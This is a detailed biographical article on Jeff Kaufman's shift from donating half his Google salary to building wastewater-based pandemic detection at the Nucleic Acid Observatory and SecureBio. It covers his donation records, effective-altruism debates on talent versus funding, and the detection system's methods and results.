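# Jeff Kaufman's move from earning to give at Google to pandemic detection at SecureBio

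## Donating from a software salary, 2008 to 2021

Jeff Kaufman is a software engineer in Boston who, with his wife Julia Wise, gave away about half of their income in most years between 2009 and 2022. Most of that money came from his job at Google. In June 2022 he left for the Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), a small project that tries to detect new pandemics early by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater, because he had come to think that his time was worth more than his donations. His case is unusually well documented because he posted his pay, donations and reasoning online throughout. The careers advice charity 80,000 Hours now features it.

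### Terms

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most with a given amount of money or time. One of its early ideas was earning to give, which means taking a higher-paid job to donate a large share of the income. In *History of "Earning to Give"* (2012), Kaufman traced the idea to a 2006 essay by Brian Tomasik on why activists should consider making lots of money. The alternative is direct work, which means doing a job that should itself reduce a problem, rather than paying others to work on it.

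The case for earning to give rests mostly on comparing what a donation can fund with what the donor could add by working for a charity directly. In 2014 Kaufman and Wise donated $128,556, which would cover just over three salaries at a charity that paid its staff $40,000 a year. If Kaufman had worked there himself, the charity would have gained less than one worker, because it would otherwise have hired someone else. His contribution would have been only the difference between his work and that person's.

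The calculation works only if the charity knows of good people it cannot afford to hire. *Talent vs. funding constraints*, an explainer on the movement's online forum, compares two imaginary organisations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has searched for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, just covers its costs, and has suitable applicants it cannot pay. The poorer organisation is funding-constrained, meaning that extra money would achieve more there than extra capable people. The richer one is talent-constrained, so extra money would do little to help it.

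### Jobs and pay

Kaufman graduated from Swarthmore College in 2008 and started that September at BBN Technologies, a research company, where he wrote tools for software that analyses human language. He records in *Money* that the job paid $65,000. In December 2010 he moved to CogoLabs, which incubated new businesses, for about the same pay. He did not choose either job in order to give more. In a 2017 talk at Swarthmore, which the college published as *Listen*, he described himself as somebody who settles for what is good enough, and credited friends with pushing him to ask whether he could earn more.

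In autumn 2011 Kaufman thought hard about founding a start-up, but he was unwilling to let it take over his life. In April 2012 he joined Google instead, to work on software that makes web pages load faster. His pay reached $213,000 in 2013, his first full year, and $325,000 in 2016, compared with a salary of $72,000 at CogoLabs. Donating also helped him negotiate his pay. In a later question-and-answer post, *AMA earning to give*, he explained that he could not seriously have called $400,000 inadequate if the money had been for himself, but he could say that it was below market and that he worked there to donate.

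### The household's record

Wise writes in *Donations and budgeting 15 years in* that the couple decided at Christmas 2008 to give away all of her salary, about $21,000, and half of his, which would have been a little over 60% of what they earned. But they had forgotten about taxes, and they managed to give 32% in the first year.

Kaufman, in *Donations*, lists every gift since 2003. The income column uses adjusted gross income, a pre-tax figure from the household's US tax return.

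| Year | Household income | Donations | Share | Kaufman's employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | $86,000 | $27,809 | 32% | BBN |
| 2011 | $63,500 | $0 | 0% | CogoLabs |
| 2014 | $256,000 | $128,556 | 50% | Google |
| 2017 | $289,000 | $142,000 | 49% | Wave, then Google |
| 2018 | $407,000 | $209,585 | 51% | Google |
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% | Google |

Kaufman and Wise gave about a third of their income in 2009 and 2010 and nothing in 2011, when they paused donations while Wise trained as a social worker. From 2012 they gave between 47% and 54% each year, except in 2013, when they gave 41%. Profiles tend to round these figures. *Jeff Kaufman* (2026), a short profile and video interview on an effective altruism website, gives the share as 50% from 2009 to 2022. That is close to the overall share for 2009 to 2021, which was 48%, because the couple earned less in the years when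 they gave a smaller share.

At first all the donations went to Oxfam America, a total of $74,575 over three years. Kaufman already knew and liked GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective ones, and he now thinks he should have followed its advice sooner. From 2012 the couple gave to the malaria charities that GiveWell recommended, or to GiveWell to pass on. They gave roughly the same amount to building the EA movement, through the Centre for Effective Altruism and later through pooled funds. In 2021 they gave $200,000 for each purpose. Kaufman is proudest of a much smaller donation, $21,053 to 80,000 Hours in November 2012.

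### The 2015 argument about talent gaps

Three years after that gift, the same charity, 80,000 Hours, argued against the movement's emphasis on giving in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015). The article called the habit of thinking mainly about moving money one of the community's more serious mistakes. It defined a cause as short of a given type of talent if one more paid worker with that talent would produce much more progress than extra funding equal to the worker's salary. Its test was to ask the people who run organisations in the field how they would trade money against hires.

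Most of the causes that effective altruists favoured were short of people by this test. Elon Musk had just donated $10 million to AI safety research, and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy had added the $1 million it estimated the remaining good proposals needed. 80,000 Hours also asked four professors of biomedical research how much annual funding they would give up for an especially good researcher. The lowest answer was around £100,000, and two of the four gave figures in the millions. The main exception was campaigning against factory farming, which had plenty of keen volunteers but no money to employ them.

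The imbalance between money and people able to do the work was expected to grow. Open Philanthropy might eventually give away $8 billion. At a 5% return, that fund would earn $400 million a year, so the grant-maker would have to spend well over that to run it down, and it was then spending tens of millions. Many people earning to give were also early in their careers and would soon donate far more. The number of people able to do the work was not about to grow as quickly. A deeper reason, offered more tentatively in a note, was that a donor can check whether bed nets arrived but can hardly supervise research, so money funds research well only when it goes to people who already share the donor's aims, and those people are scarce.

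The evidence is thin in places, since four professors are a small sample and much of the rest came from conversations with leaders of organisations. Others in the movement disagreed about what followed from it. The median estimate among 80,000 Hours staff had been that 15% of altruistic graduates should earn to give in the long term. Wildeford (2015), in *Peter Hurford thinks that a large proportion of people should earn to give...*, suggested 50% and perhaps as much as 80%, because each charity worker could put so much money to use. The Against Malaria Foundation, for instance, needed a couple of people to run it and could absorb millions. 80,000 Hours replied that GiveWell had picked that charity because money was its main constraint, and that starting from GiveWell's own staffing would lead to the opposite answer. That objection to the example is fair, but it doesn't settle the right ratio.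 A year later MacAskill (2016), who had helped make the case for direct work, warned in *Should you switch away from earning to give?* against overcorrecting and wanted each person to follow their comparative advantage.

Kaufman came to accept the article's premise. He has since said that a great deal of important work once went unfunded, that Open Philanthropy's arrival changed this, and that by 2015 the movement should have stopped presenting giving as its core. But he belonged to two of the groups that the article listed as people who should probably keep earning to give: those already partway down that path and doing well, and prominent advocates with press coverage.

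### Wave, January to June 2017

Kaufman's first attempt at direct work was a job in global poverty at Wave, a start-up that let migrants send money to East Africa cheaply. Wave was also building a mobile money system in Ethiopia that would let people hold and transfer cash using a basic phone. In his Swarthmore talk, Kaufman valued only what one extra employee would add, pointing out that a 51st member of staff at Wikipedia would not produce 2% more of Wikipedia. An extra employee at Wave would work on the new system, so he did not count the existing transfer business.

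In *Estimating the Value of Mobile Money*, Kaufman (2016) started from a study of M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile money service. As he first read it, access to M-Pesa raised the logarithm of a person's consumption by 0.012, which means consumption rose by a little over 1%. He compared this with GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households. Its grants came to $288 per person for people living on $238 a year, which raised the logarithm by 0.79, or 66 times as much. Delivering $288 cost about $360, so he divided $360 by 66 and valued a year of access for one person at about the same as a $5.45 donation to GiveDirectly. At that rate, bringing mobile money to 94 million Ethiopians a year sooner was worth about $500 million.

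Kaufman called the estimate very rough, and its first version contained two errors that had shifted the result by factors of 2.3 and 1.5. One of the study's authors then told him that the 0.012 measured the effect of one additional M-Pesa agent nearby. People typically had about nine, so the benefit of access might be more than nine times larger, which Kaufman thought was possibly too big to believe. One commenter put the chance of a success on Kenya's scale below one in ten. Kaufman answered that he thought Wave's chances were well above 50%, but that he had used 50% to be cautious.

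Kaufman (2017) explained his decision to leave Google for Wave in *Leaving Google, Joining Wave*. He assumed three years on the project, credit shared among Wave's employees, a gain of one year for one large country, and a 50% chance of failure. He still estimated that the work was worth over twice what he could donate from Google. Wave paid $168,000 plus stock options, about half his Google pay, and he planned to give 30% of it, so his donations would fall from around $150,000 a year to $50,000.

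Wave laid Kaufman off on 19 June 2017, after five months, because it had decided that building an East African payment system with engineers who lived in the United States was a poor idea. His family was not willing to move to Africa. The estimate had allowed for the project failing, but not for it continuing without him.

### The return to Google

In *What's Next?*, written the day after the layoff, Kaufman (2017) said he needed a job in Boston with some income, colleagues in the same room, and about 45 hours of work a week. His default was to return to earning to give, but he also considered alternatives, noting that the movement had come to see talent as its main bottleneck. Founding an organisation suited his abilities but would bring uncertainty and hours that were hard to limit. Most jobs at EA organisations would be remote, and the one opening he named was at Wise's employer. Biotechnology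 was a strong local industry, but he expected that a software engineer would mainly support biologists with doctorates, and that nobody would give much weight to his views on safety.

Many people Kaufman respected favoured working on AI risk, so he spent most of July reading about it and interviewing researchers. He ended up unsure whether the field should be a high priority, because experts disagreed too widely on basic questions and he thought that settling them would take a much deeper knowledge of machine learning than he had (Kaufman 2017, *Superintelligence Risk Project*). By then he was already back at Google. He announced in August that he had returned and would go back to giving half (Kaufman 2017, *Rejoining Google*).

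He had therefore gone back to a path he no longer thought was the best one. In comments on *My Mid-Career Transition into Biosecurity* (Kaufman 2023), he said that his view had changed around 2016, but that he kept earning because he could not find a project that fitted his interests, abilities and constraints. His posts from the time are consistent with this. In a footnote to the January 2017 announcement, he already doubted the value of earning to give now that EA had so much more money. He thought extra donations might do only as much good as gifts to GiveDirectly, when GiveWell rated the Against Malaria Foundation about five times higher.

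Less evidence from the time supports his account of biosecurity. In the 2026 interview he recalled that he had considered the field in 2017, talked to some people, and concluded that there was not much a software engineer could do. The post of June 2017 has only the few lines on biotechnology, which suggest the same conclusion. Still, the conclusion was reasonable. When 80,000 Hours listed the people most needed for work on global catastrophic risks (harms on a worldwide scale, such as an engineered pandemic) in 2015, it named scientists who understood bioengineering, policy experts, AI researchers and a few others, but no programmers. Kaufman's last formal training in biology was in ninth grade. A field can badly need people and still have no use for a particular person. 80,000 Hours made this point when it revised its message in *Think twice before talking about talent gaps*, which held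 that problem areas lack specific skills and are rarely short of "talent" in general.

In *Simultaneous Shortage and Oversupply*, Kaufman wondered why organisations had unfilled openings for programmers when he knew a number of other engineers at Google who wanted more directly useful work. His guesses included pay, experience and aversion to risk, but he put location first and used himself as the example.

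The couple made their largest gifts during these years of waiting. They gave roughly $1.93 million between 2008 and 2021, about $1.25 million of it in 2017 or later, after Kaufman had concluded that his time would probably do more good than his money. In 2021 Google promoted him and paid him $634,000, nearly ten times his first salary. That year 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?* revisited the 2015 argument and found that the surplus of money relative to people who could use it had grown after several years of very high investment returns.

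## The decision to leave Google, spring 2022

Kaufman first came across the idea of a pandemic detection centre in a forum post, *Concrete biosecurity projects (some of which could be big)* (Snyder-Beattie and Alley, 2022). Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran biosecurity grants at Open Philanthropy, and Ethan Alley, who ran the vaccine start-up Alvea, thought most of the projects they listed could each cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% or more. They put an early detection centre first. In a talk about the project's history, Kaufman recalled thinking that it would be really good if some people went to work on that (*Transcript*, Kaufman, 2026). At the time of the post, he was the technical lead of a team of six at Google.

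### From a conversation to a new job

On his last day at Google, Kaufman published *Leaving Google, Joining the Nucleic Acid Observatory* (2022), which gives a timeline of his decision. On the weekend of 26 March, he talked with friends from the effective altruism (EA) movement whom he had not seen for some time, and began thinking again about more directly useful work. One of them, who worked at 80,000 Hours, emailed him on 28 March, which got him thinking that he might find useful in-person work in biology in Boston. Three days later he wrote that EA now had so much more money that he was "back to thinking about doing something other than earning to give".

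He spent April asking for advice. He wrote to the biosecurity researcher Will Bradshaw on 4 April and to Chris Bakerlee of Open Philanthropy on 8 April, and Bakerlee suggested people to talk to. He discussed his options with quite a few others during two weeks in the UK. In May he worked through two biosecurity reading lists that 80,000 Hours linked to, and talked to three groups he was seriously considering: the NAO, Alvea and SecureDNA. Longterm Wiki's *Biosecurity Organizations* describes SecureDNA as a Swiss foundation that provides free software for screening DNA synthesis, the manufacture of DNA to order.

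At dinner with his housemates on 23 May, Kaufman realised he was very unlikely to stay at Google, because he had three strong options and several other ideas if those fell through. He gave notice the next day, before choosing the NAO on 4 June. His last day at Google was 10 June, and he started at the NAO on 13 June, eleven weeks after the first conversation.

Kaufman gave notice before choosing his next job, but the risk was limited because he had several options and could lose any one of them. When he left for Wave, he had depended on a single project. In 2023, he guessed that what stops other people in mid-career from moving is mostly aversion to risk and a lack of slack, since someone who spends most of what they earn may use up their savings and be unable to go back. Kaufman's household had more slack than most, having given away half its income for a decade.

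The 2026 profile *Jeff Kaufman* attributes the change to a conversation with someone from 80,000 Hours. The timeline only partly supports this, because Kaufman already doubted that giving was his best option. His friend pointed him to a field where he might find a job that let him act on that doubt.

### More money, better feedback and a job in Boston

Kaufman gave three reasons for leaving. EA had substantially more money, so earning to give mattered less relative to work that did not depend on donations. He had long been sceptical of work on existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) because it lacked good feedback, but in several areas people could now tell whether they were making progress. He had also found a job in Boston that used his skills and let him work alongside colleagues in person.

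He later called the money his biggest motivation, because he thought organisations would probably rather have his time than his donations. The best evidence for this was the 2021 review by 80,000 Hours, in which Benjamin Todd estimated that the funds committed to EA had grown from about $10 billion in 2015 to almost $50 billion, or 37% a year, while the number of people was growing at around 15%. Todd illustrated the effect with what he called semi-made-up numbers. In 2015, $10 billion could yield $200 million a year indefinitely at 2%. Employing 30% of the movement's 2,500 people at $100,000 each would cost $75 million, leaving a surplus of $125 million a year. By 2021, $50 billion could yield $1 billion a year, and employing 30% of 7,500 people would cost $225 million, leaving $775 million.

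Much of this wealth consisted of stakes in Facebook and in FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange. Todd warned that FTX could easily lose 80% of its value and that a crash in technology stocks and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely in the short term. Kaufman was therefore basing a long-term career decision partly on asset prices. FTX collapsed five months after he left Google.

The argument also fits some of his donations better than others. Todd found the surplus mainly in work on the long-term future and in building the movement, and thought it less obvious in global health. Half of what Kaufman and Wise gave in 2021 went to global health. Malaria charities could still use that money, so the growth of EA's funds elsewhere does not show that these donations were doing less good. To prefer working at the NAO to making those donations, Kaufman also had to judge that reducing the risk of a catastrophic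 pandemic was worth more than preventing malaria. Even within work on catastrophic risks, Todd noted that donors had found it easier to turn money into progress in biosecurity than in AI safety, because a conventional biosecurity field already existed.

Kaufman claimed only that it had become practical to tell whether you are "making good progress and executing well". Engineers who build a detection system can measure how many samples they process and how common a virus must be before they find it, but they cannot observe the pandemics they have made less likely. Kaufman accepted this in October 2023, when he wrote that the NAO did not yet have a system that could flag anything. In one sense, he wrote, his impact so far was zero, though he expected his eventual impact to be much larger than if he had kept donating. The feedback he valued shows whether the system works, but whether it is worth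 building remains a matter of judgement. Still, this was more feedback than he had found when he looked into AI risk in 2017.

The job in Boston removed the obstacle that had sent Kaufman back to Google. His requirements had hardly changed since 2017, and he had no more training in biology than before, but he now had three groups to choose from and offered to tell other software engineers about several more openings. In 2025 he recalled that he had prepared mainly by reading and by asking people in the field what was missing. A side project on air filtration had not helped much, but his years of writing in public had made him "a bit of a known quantity", which helped a lot. Few software engineers at Google had that advantage, so his quick success in finding a role is weak evidence of how others would fare.

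In his 2021 review, Todd urged people who were earning to give to seriously consider whether they could switch. His exceptions included people with personal constraints, people who could not find another suitable role, and people with unusually high earnings. All three exceptions applied to Kaufman until May 2022. The NAO job removed the first two, but his earnings were still unusually high.

### How many donors is one worker worth?

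Six weeks before he left, Kaufman (2022), in *Increasing Demandingness in EA*, tried to quantify how far the balance had moved from money to people. He was writing about how much the movement asks of its members, who had traditionally done their share if they gave 10% of their income. He imagined a group of such donors in which the movement could persuade one to start working in one of 80,000 Hours' priority areas, but N others would become discouraged and stop donating. He asked how large N could be before the trade stopped being worthwhile, and conceded that the choice was partly a false dilemma.

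For 2012 he put N at about 3, because EA was short of money and a new movement needed members. For 2015 he put it at about 30. People in typical earning-to-give jobs could donate at most about 60% of their income, or 6 times the usual 10%, and he multiplied that 6 by 5 to allow for the argument 80,000 Hours had made that year about talent gaps. For 2022 he valued a typical 10% donor at $10,000 a year and a similar person in a priority area at about $3 million a year, a ratio of 300.

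Dividing the numbers by 6 converts them from people giving 10% into people giving 60%, which makes them easier to apply to earning to give. In 2012, one person doing direct work was worth half of a donor giving 60%, so someone able to give that much did more good by donating. By 2015 a direct worker was worth 5 of these donors, and by 2022 about 50. The comparison is loose because the 2012 figure also reflects the value of keeping members in a young movement, but it matches the change in Kaufman's views.

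Kaufman, however, gave far more than a typical donor. He and Wise donated $400,000 in 2021, 40 times the $10,000 in his estimate. If his work was worth $3 million a year, it was worth 7.5 times their donations. The case for his own move was therefore much weaker than a ratio of 300 suggests, and if his work was worth only $400,000, there would have been no case. His work may have been worth more than $3 million, since he had based that figure on someone no stronger than the typical person giving 10%. But in his June post he didn't estimate the value of the NAO job, as he had done in detail for Wave.

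The $3 million was a guess, and Kaufman said he had not found any public estimates to check it against. A commenter, tylermaule, thought it was too high but pointed to a published range that included it, $400,000 to $4 million. That range comes from Todd's 2021 review and, like Kaufman's figure, is in donations per year. Todd wrote that he would typically prefer one more person in a junior or supporting role, such as a research assistant or an operations specialist, to one more donor giving that amount every year. For people who could lead large projects or evaluate grants, his figure was typically over $3 million a year and often over $10 million. He offered all of these as personal judgements that varied hugely with how well the person fitted the role, so they do little to confirm Kaufman's guess. Kaufman may also have absorbed the article's general view before he made the guess, since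 he replied that he had missed the range when he skimmed the article again for his post.

Employers had given lower figures a few years earlier. For *Working at effective altruist organisations*, written around 2017, 80,000 Hours asked organisations how much funding they would have traded for their most recent hire. The answers averaged $126,000 to $505,000 a year, and 80,000 Hours warned that employers had an incentive to inflate them to attract applicants. The table shows the value of N that each estimate implies if a 10% donor is worth $10,000 a year.

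| Source | Value of one worker per year | Implied N |
|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours, employers' average, about 2017 | $126,000 to $505,000 | 13 to 51 |
| 80,000 Hours, supporting roles, 2021 | $400,000 to $4 million | 40 to 400 |
| Kaufman, April 2022 | $3 million | 300 |
| 80,000 Hours, leadership roles, 2021 | Over $3 million, often over $10 million | Over 300, often over 1,000 |

Kaufman's figure of 30 for 2015 is well within the range that employers implied two years later. A rise from 30 to 300 would mean that the new money had made each extra worker about ten times as valuable relative to a donor. An increase is plausible, but its size is based on Kaufman and Todd's judgement. The value of a donor is also uncertain. In *EA and the current funding situation*, MacAskill (2022) recalled an early estimate that one pledge to give 10% would bring in about $70,000 over the donor's life, in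 present value. That is only seven years of giving at Kaufman's rate, and a lower value for donors would make N higher.

Todd's figures also apply to people who get the job. He counted about 240 supporting roles a year in the top problem areas, and perhaps 1,000 people early in their careers who were looking for one. If one in four succeeded, the expected value of trying would fall from $3 million to $750,000, and N would fall to 75. In the comments on *Doubling costs to get +10% labour doesn’t seem like a great deal*, Todd agreed that someone earning to give was far from guaranteed to find a suitable role. Another commenter suspected that the next-best hire would be only marginally worse than a newcomer with no non-profit experience. Todd answered that he had already tried to allow for this in his estimates.

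A commenter called lexande took the point about access to jobs furthest, and disputed Kaufman's premise that people had replaced money as the main constraint. Lexande argued that EA had more of both than it knew what to do with. Some fields lacked workers with particular abilities, but most people could not acquire those abilities however hard they tried. Their applications might even do harm by taking up interviewers' time, whereas money "basically can't hurt". Lexande thought that donating would remain the most useful thing many people could do, and that a movement that stressed direct work was telling them they had nothing to contribute.

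Tylermaule agreed and suggested that the scarce people were founders of organisations and very large projects. Lexande doubted that more founders would help, because organisations with the right aims often existed already and could not grow, perhaps for lack of managers. Both objected to using N as a guide for the whole movement, and they have a good case there, because 300 is the value of a success and most people who try may not succeed. The objection applies less to Kaufman's own move, because he managed four of the six people on his team at Google and had three strong options within a month of writing the post.

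Michael Townsend, who worked at Giving What We Can, the organisation behind the 10% pledge, questioned whether the movement had to choose between giving and direct work. He thought giving was a common first step into EA and would lead more people into direct work than it kept out, though he did not expect most people who pledged to make the move. Kaufman's history fits this view well, since he gave for more than a decade and friends in the movement prompted his change. But one case can't show what proportion of givers make the move, and Townsend acknowledged that his employer's work depended partly on his being right.

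Kaufman did not see how to encourage people who would thrive in direct work without driving away people for whom it was too big a sacrifice. In June he wrote that he had mixed feelings about the growing pressure on people's careers, but that it had pushed him in a good direction.

### Why biosecurity, and why the NAO

In 2023, a reader asked Kaufman about choosing biology over AI safety, which might have been a more natural choice for a programmer worried about catastrophic risks. He replied that some areas of biology, including his own, are also very computational. He strongly valued living in Boston and working with people in person, and biology looked better for both. He had also thought the EA community was investing too much in AI relative to biology. Asked whether he still thought so, he said it was probably true but that he hadn't been thinking about it much, because none of his decisions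 depended on it.

Only the last of these reasons concerns which field needed people more. Todd gave it some support in his review, where he remarked that few members of the movement worked in biosecurity. The other reasons concern personal fit, and Kaufman did not argue that pandemics were a greater danger than AI. Someone with the same skills who lived in San Francisco could have accepted everything he said and chosen AI.

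Kaufman explained in 2025 that he chose the NAO because it was trying to solve a really important problem and had a lot of good people, but needed skills he had. He thought the group was "too academic", with too little experience of building things, learning by doing and moving quickly. He had been a professional programmer for fourteen years and thought his skills would complement theirs.

This also addresses Kaufman's 2017 worry about playing only a supporting role in biotechnology. He thought a senior person without biological training could be very useful alongside specialists who were busy or lacked that person's skills, as long as enough of the team had real training. Such a team can probably find another scientist more easily than an experienced engineer who will accept a non-profit salary, so Kaufman may have been much better than the next-best hire. He believes his skills did turn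 out to be complementary, though he also said that what had proved useful was so particular to him and the role that listing it might not help anyone else.

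## What the move cost and what the work produced, 2022 to 2026

The household gave $400,000 in 2021 and $74,000 in 2023, the first full year without a Google salary. The table continues Kaufman's record. The last column shows how much went to GiveWell, the couple's main way of giving to global health.

| Year | Household income | Donations | Share | Of which to GiveWell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $782,000 | $400,000 | 51% | $200,000 |
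| 2022 | $369,000 | $183,000 | 50% | $62,000 |
| 2023 | $153,800 | $74,000 | 48% | $35,000 |
| 2024 | $154,400 | $80,100 | 52% | $16,000 |
| 2025 | $176,400 | $142,484 | 81% | $10,543 |

The size of the drop in giving depends on which years are compared. Between 2021 and 2023 it was $326,000, but 2021 was the couple's peak. They gave an average of about $277,000 a year from 2018 to 2021 and about $99,000 from 2023 to 2025, a difference of $178,000. That difference is probably too low an estimate, because Kaufman's pay was still rising when he left and the couple drew on savings in 2025 to give sooner. If they had given half their income that year as usual, the gap would have been nearly $200,000. The figures cover two earners, so changes in Wise's pay also affect them.

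The causes the couple supported also changed. Their gifts to the Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which pays for building the movement, fell from $200,000 in 2021 to nothing from 2023 onwards, and GiveWell's share of their donations fell to 7% in 2025. The move explains only part of this. In 2023 and 2024 they gave $101,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in the US government, and in 2025 most of their money went to groups working on AI policy. If Kaufman had stayed at Google and his priorities had changed in the same way, much of the extra money would have gone to AI policy rather than to malaria or the EA movement.

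### Forgone pay

At a non-profit, Kaufman could ask his employer to pay him less instead of donating. In *Passing Up Pay*, Kaufman (2022) worked through an example a month after changing jobs. A couple earning $300,000 donate half, pay $51,000 in tax and keep $99,000. Their employers pay another $22,000 in payroll tax. If the couple ask for $130,000 instead and donate nothing, they still keep $99,000, but the total tax bill falls from $73,000 to $40,000. The employers save $183,000, whereas charities would have received $150,000. The $33,000 difference arises because donations reduce federal income tax but not Social Security, Medicare or Massachusetts state tax.

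Kaufman had many objections to forgoing pay. It makes sense only if no other organisation would do more good with the money, and people may overrate the one they work for. An employer might say it would pay the full salary but balk if someone asked for it. Colleagues could come under pressure to accept less, and he thought it was much easier to pressure them into that than into donating. Forgone pay is also harder to prove than a donation, which mattered to a couple whom others held up as an example. If a large funder would have covered the salary anyway, forgoing it mostly frees money for that funder's other grants, but he was content with that because he liked how such funders chose their grants.

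Kaufman concluded that taking less pay would suit most people who would otherwise donate to their own employer, but he was less sure about his own family. Two years after leaving Google, he was surprised to find that his household was $9,000 richer, after inflation, than when he left, even though it had been giving away half of a smaller income. He then asked for a pay cut of $15,000 a year, about 10% of his salary. He liked the idea of putting his own money into the project because he was asking others to fund it.

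In August 2025 Kaufman raised his pay cut to $135,000 a year, three-quarters of his salary, which had since grown. He did this partly because Wise's employer had stopped allowing the same arrangement. He gave up $61,000 in 2025 and $22,500 in the first two months of 2026. He then ended the pay cut because he wanted more choice over where the money went. The lack of choice had been the first objection on his list.

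Kaufman's donation totals exclude forgone pay and gifts to political campaigns; the campaign gifts came to $29,200 in 2025. With both included, the couple gave up about $233,000 that year, close to what they donated in 2019. They could do this only by spending savings, much of it built up while he was at Google.

### From MIT project to SecureBio Detection

The NAO began in 2021 as a project of the Sculpting Evolution group at MIT, according to SecureBio, the non-profit that now runs it. The MIT group and SecureBio ran it together for a time, but by early 2025 it had moved fully into SecureBio. It became SecureBio Detection in March 2026. SecureBio (2026) said the separate name had been useful during the collaboration but now made it harder to see how the organisation's parts fitted together.

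Kaufman joined as an individual contributor, and later introduced himself as the project's co-lead in a talk on its computational methods (Kaufman, in *Detection of Asymptomatically Spreading Pathogens*). He is now Director of Detection and leads one of SecureBio's two divisions. The other evaluates the biological risks of AI models. In the interview for *Jeff Kaufman*, he said the work was not far from what he had done before. It involves processing very large datasets efficiently and turning colleagues' somewhat vague ideas of what they are looking for into programs that flag the right sequences for a person.

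In his November 2026 talk about the project's history, Kaufman warned that his account would sound neater than the events had been. He said key decisions had come from mistakes, personality conflicts and luck. His own path may also look neater in hindsight than it was, since nothing he wrote in June 2022 suggests he expected to run the project.

### How the system works

Kaufman points out in the interview that people have discovered every known pandemic by noticing symptoms, especially unusual clusters of them. This method fails for a virus that, like HIV, spreads for a long time before anyone looks ill. The Nucleic Acid Observatory gave a faster-spreading HIV as an example of what it worries about most. Kaufman calls such an outbreak a stealth pandemic and fears that it could infect almost everyone before anyone knew about it. The project is less concerned about a virus like Ebola because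 people would notice it immediately.

Standard laboratory tests such as PCR look for a sequence chosen beforehand, so they cannot find a virus that nobody suspects. SecureBio therefore uses metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. It mainly samples wastewater and nasal swabs. Wastewater covers almost everyone in a city, but very little of the genetic material in it comes from any one human virus. Nasal swabs contain much more of the viruses that infect the airways, but staff have to collect them from one person at a time.

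The wastewater comes through CASPER, a network of laboratories and treatment plants across the United States. The network typically sequences about a billion read pairs per sample, according to SecureBio's *Scaling a robust approach to pathogen early warning*. A read pair is a short fragment of genetic material read from both ends. Software compares the reads with known viruses and raises an alert if it finds a dangerous one. It also searches for signs of genetic engineering, such as a fragment that joins part of a known virus to a sequence that does not belong there.

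The software flags only a small fraction of reads for human review, but as the volume grew, even this threatened to overwhelm the reviewers. SecureBio now gives flagged reads to leading AI models, along with a scoring guide and access to a standard tool for searching sequence databases. The models handle the clear-cut cases and have cut the reviewers' workload by about 80%.

How early the system could detect an outbreak depends on how much of a virus reaches the sewers. The group's paper in *The Lancet Microbe* estimates this with RA(1%), the fraction of all sequencing reads that come from a virus when 1% of the population has it or has recently caught it. SecureBio's *Our Research on Wastewater Sequencing Sensitivity Now in The Lancet Microbe* explains that the researchers estimated RA(1%) by comparing the amounts of known viruses in wastewater data with public health estimates of how many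 people were infected.

If the fraction rises in proportion to the number of infections, the expected number of reads from a virus is

depth × RA(1%) × (share of people infected ÷ 1%).

Suppose, for illustration, that RA(1%) for some virus is one in 100 million. A sample of a billion read pairs would then contain about ten reads from the virus when 1% of people were infected, and about one when 0.1% were, so detecting the outbreak at a tenth of the size takes ten times as much sequencing. The amount of sequencing needed also varies greatly between viruses. The NAO thought that its early data was already very sensitive to viruses that infect the gut, but that finding others in time would take far more sequencing.

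This was feasible because the price of sequencing had fallen below $1,000 per billion read pairs, an eighth of what the NAO had estimated two years earlier. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, then gave the project $3 million to expand its sequencing over one year.

### What the system has found

In early 2025, the Nucleic Acid Observatory sequenced 270 billion read pairs in three months, more than in all previous years combined (Nucleic Acid Observatory, 2025). It sequenced another 487 billion in the second quarter (*NAO Updates, July 2025*). By the end of that year, CASPER had sequenced 1,206 samples from 27 sites in nine states, covering 13 million people. CASPER has since contributed most of the metagenomic wastewater data in the main US public archive.

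Measles provides the clearest evidence that the system can find rare infections. CASPER first detected measles from a single case in an area of more than a million people, and had detected it 21 times by March 2026. SecureBio notes that these detections do not establish how sensitive the system is, because nobody has counted the measles cases it missed in the areas it monitors.

Sequencing also provides more detail than a positive test. In November 2025, at a site downstream from an international airport, SecureBio detected mumps that exactly matched a vaccine strain used outside the United States. It concluded that the virus probably came from a traveller vaccinated shortly before flying. SecureBio later found wild mumps as well.

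SecureBio's field samplers had collected over 16,000 nasal swabs in Boston by March 2026, three-quarters of them during that winter's respiratory season. The swabs contained four coronaviruses other than the one that causes COVID-19 and more than a dozen types of rhinovirus, a common cause of colds. The group recovered nearly complete genomes for many of these viruses.

Detecting engineered viruses is closer to the project's purpose, but there is less evidence of how well the system does it. In an early test on 35 billion read pairs of wastewater data, the software raised 14 alerts. Reviewers could quickly dismiss 13 as false, and the other was a known engineered sequence derived from HIV. The test shows that the software can pick out a real engineered sequence without raising an unmanageable number of false alarms, but not how many such sequences it would miss. To measure that, someone has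 to add engineered material without telling the analysts. The NAO said it hoped to start such tests in the second half of 2025, first by adding sequences to the data and then with real viral particles. In 2026, SecureBio still listed tests by simulated attackers among its plans for the coming year.

In October 2023, Kaufman called his impact zero because the NAO could not yet flag anything. The project now regularly detects known viruses, looks for engineered ones and alerts local health officials. His standard for success is higher. He wants stealth pathogens to stop being a global catastrophic risk, ideally because attackers know they would be caught and don't try.

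The results do not show how much of the progress is due to Kaufman. In comments in 2026, he said that to decide whether to stay at SecureBio, he would need to estimate how likely someone is to engineer a pathogen, how much earlier the project would flag it, how much harm this would prevent, and what he personally adds. He also wondered whether SecureBio's presence discourages others from working on the problem. He was not considering leaving, and raised these questions only to illustrate how hard such judgements are.

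### The OpenAI Foundation grant

Kaufman had joined the project partly because money seemed plentiful, but by 2026 it was short of money. Its laboratory could process more than 80 samples a week but processed far fewer because of the cost of supplies, and the group was raising funds to speed up detection. In the second half of the year, SecureBio announced that the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns about a quarter of the AI company OpenAI, had given Detection $17.2 million, 43 times what Kaufman and Wise donated in their best year.

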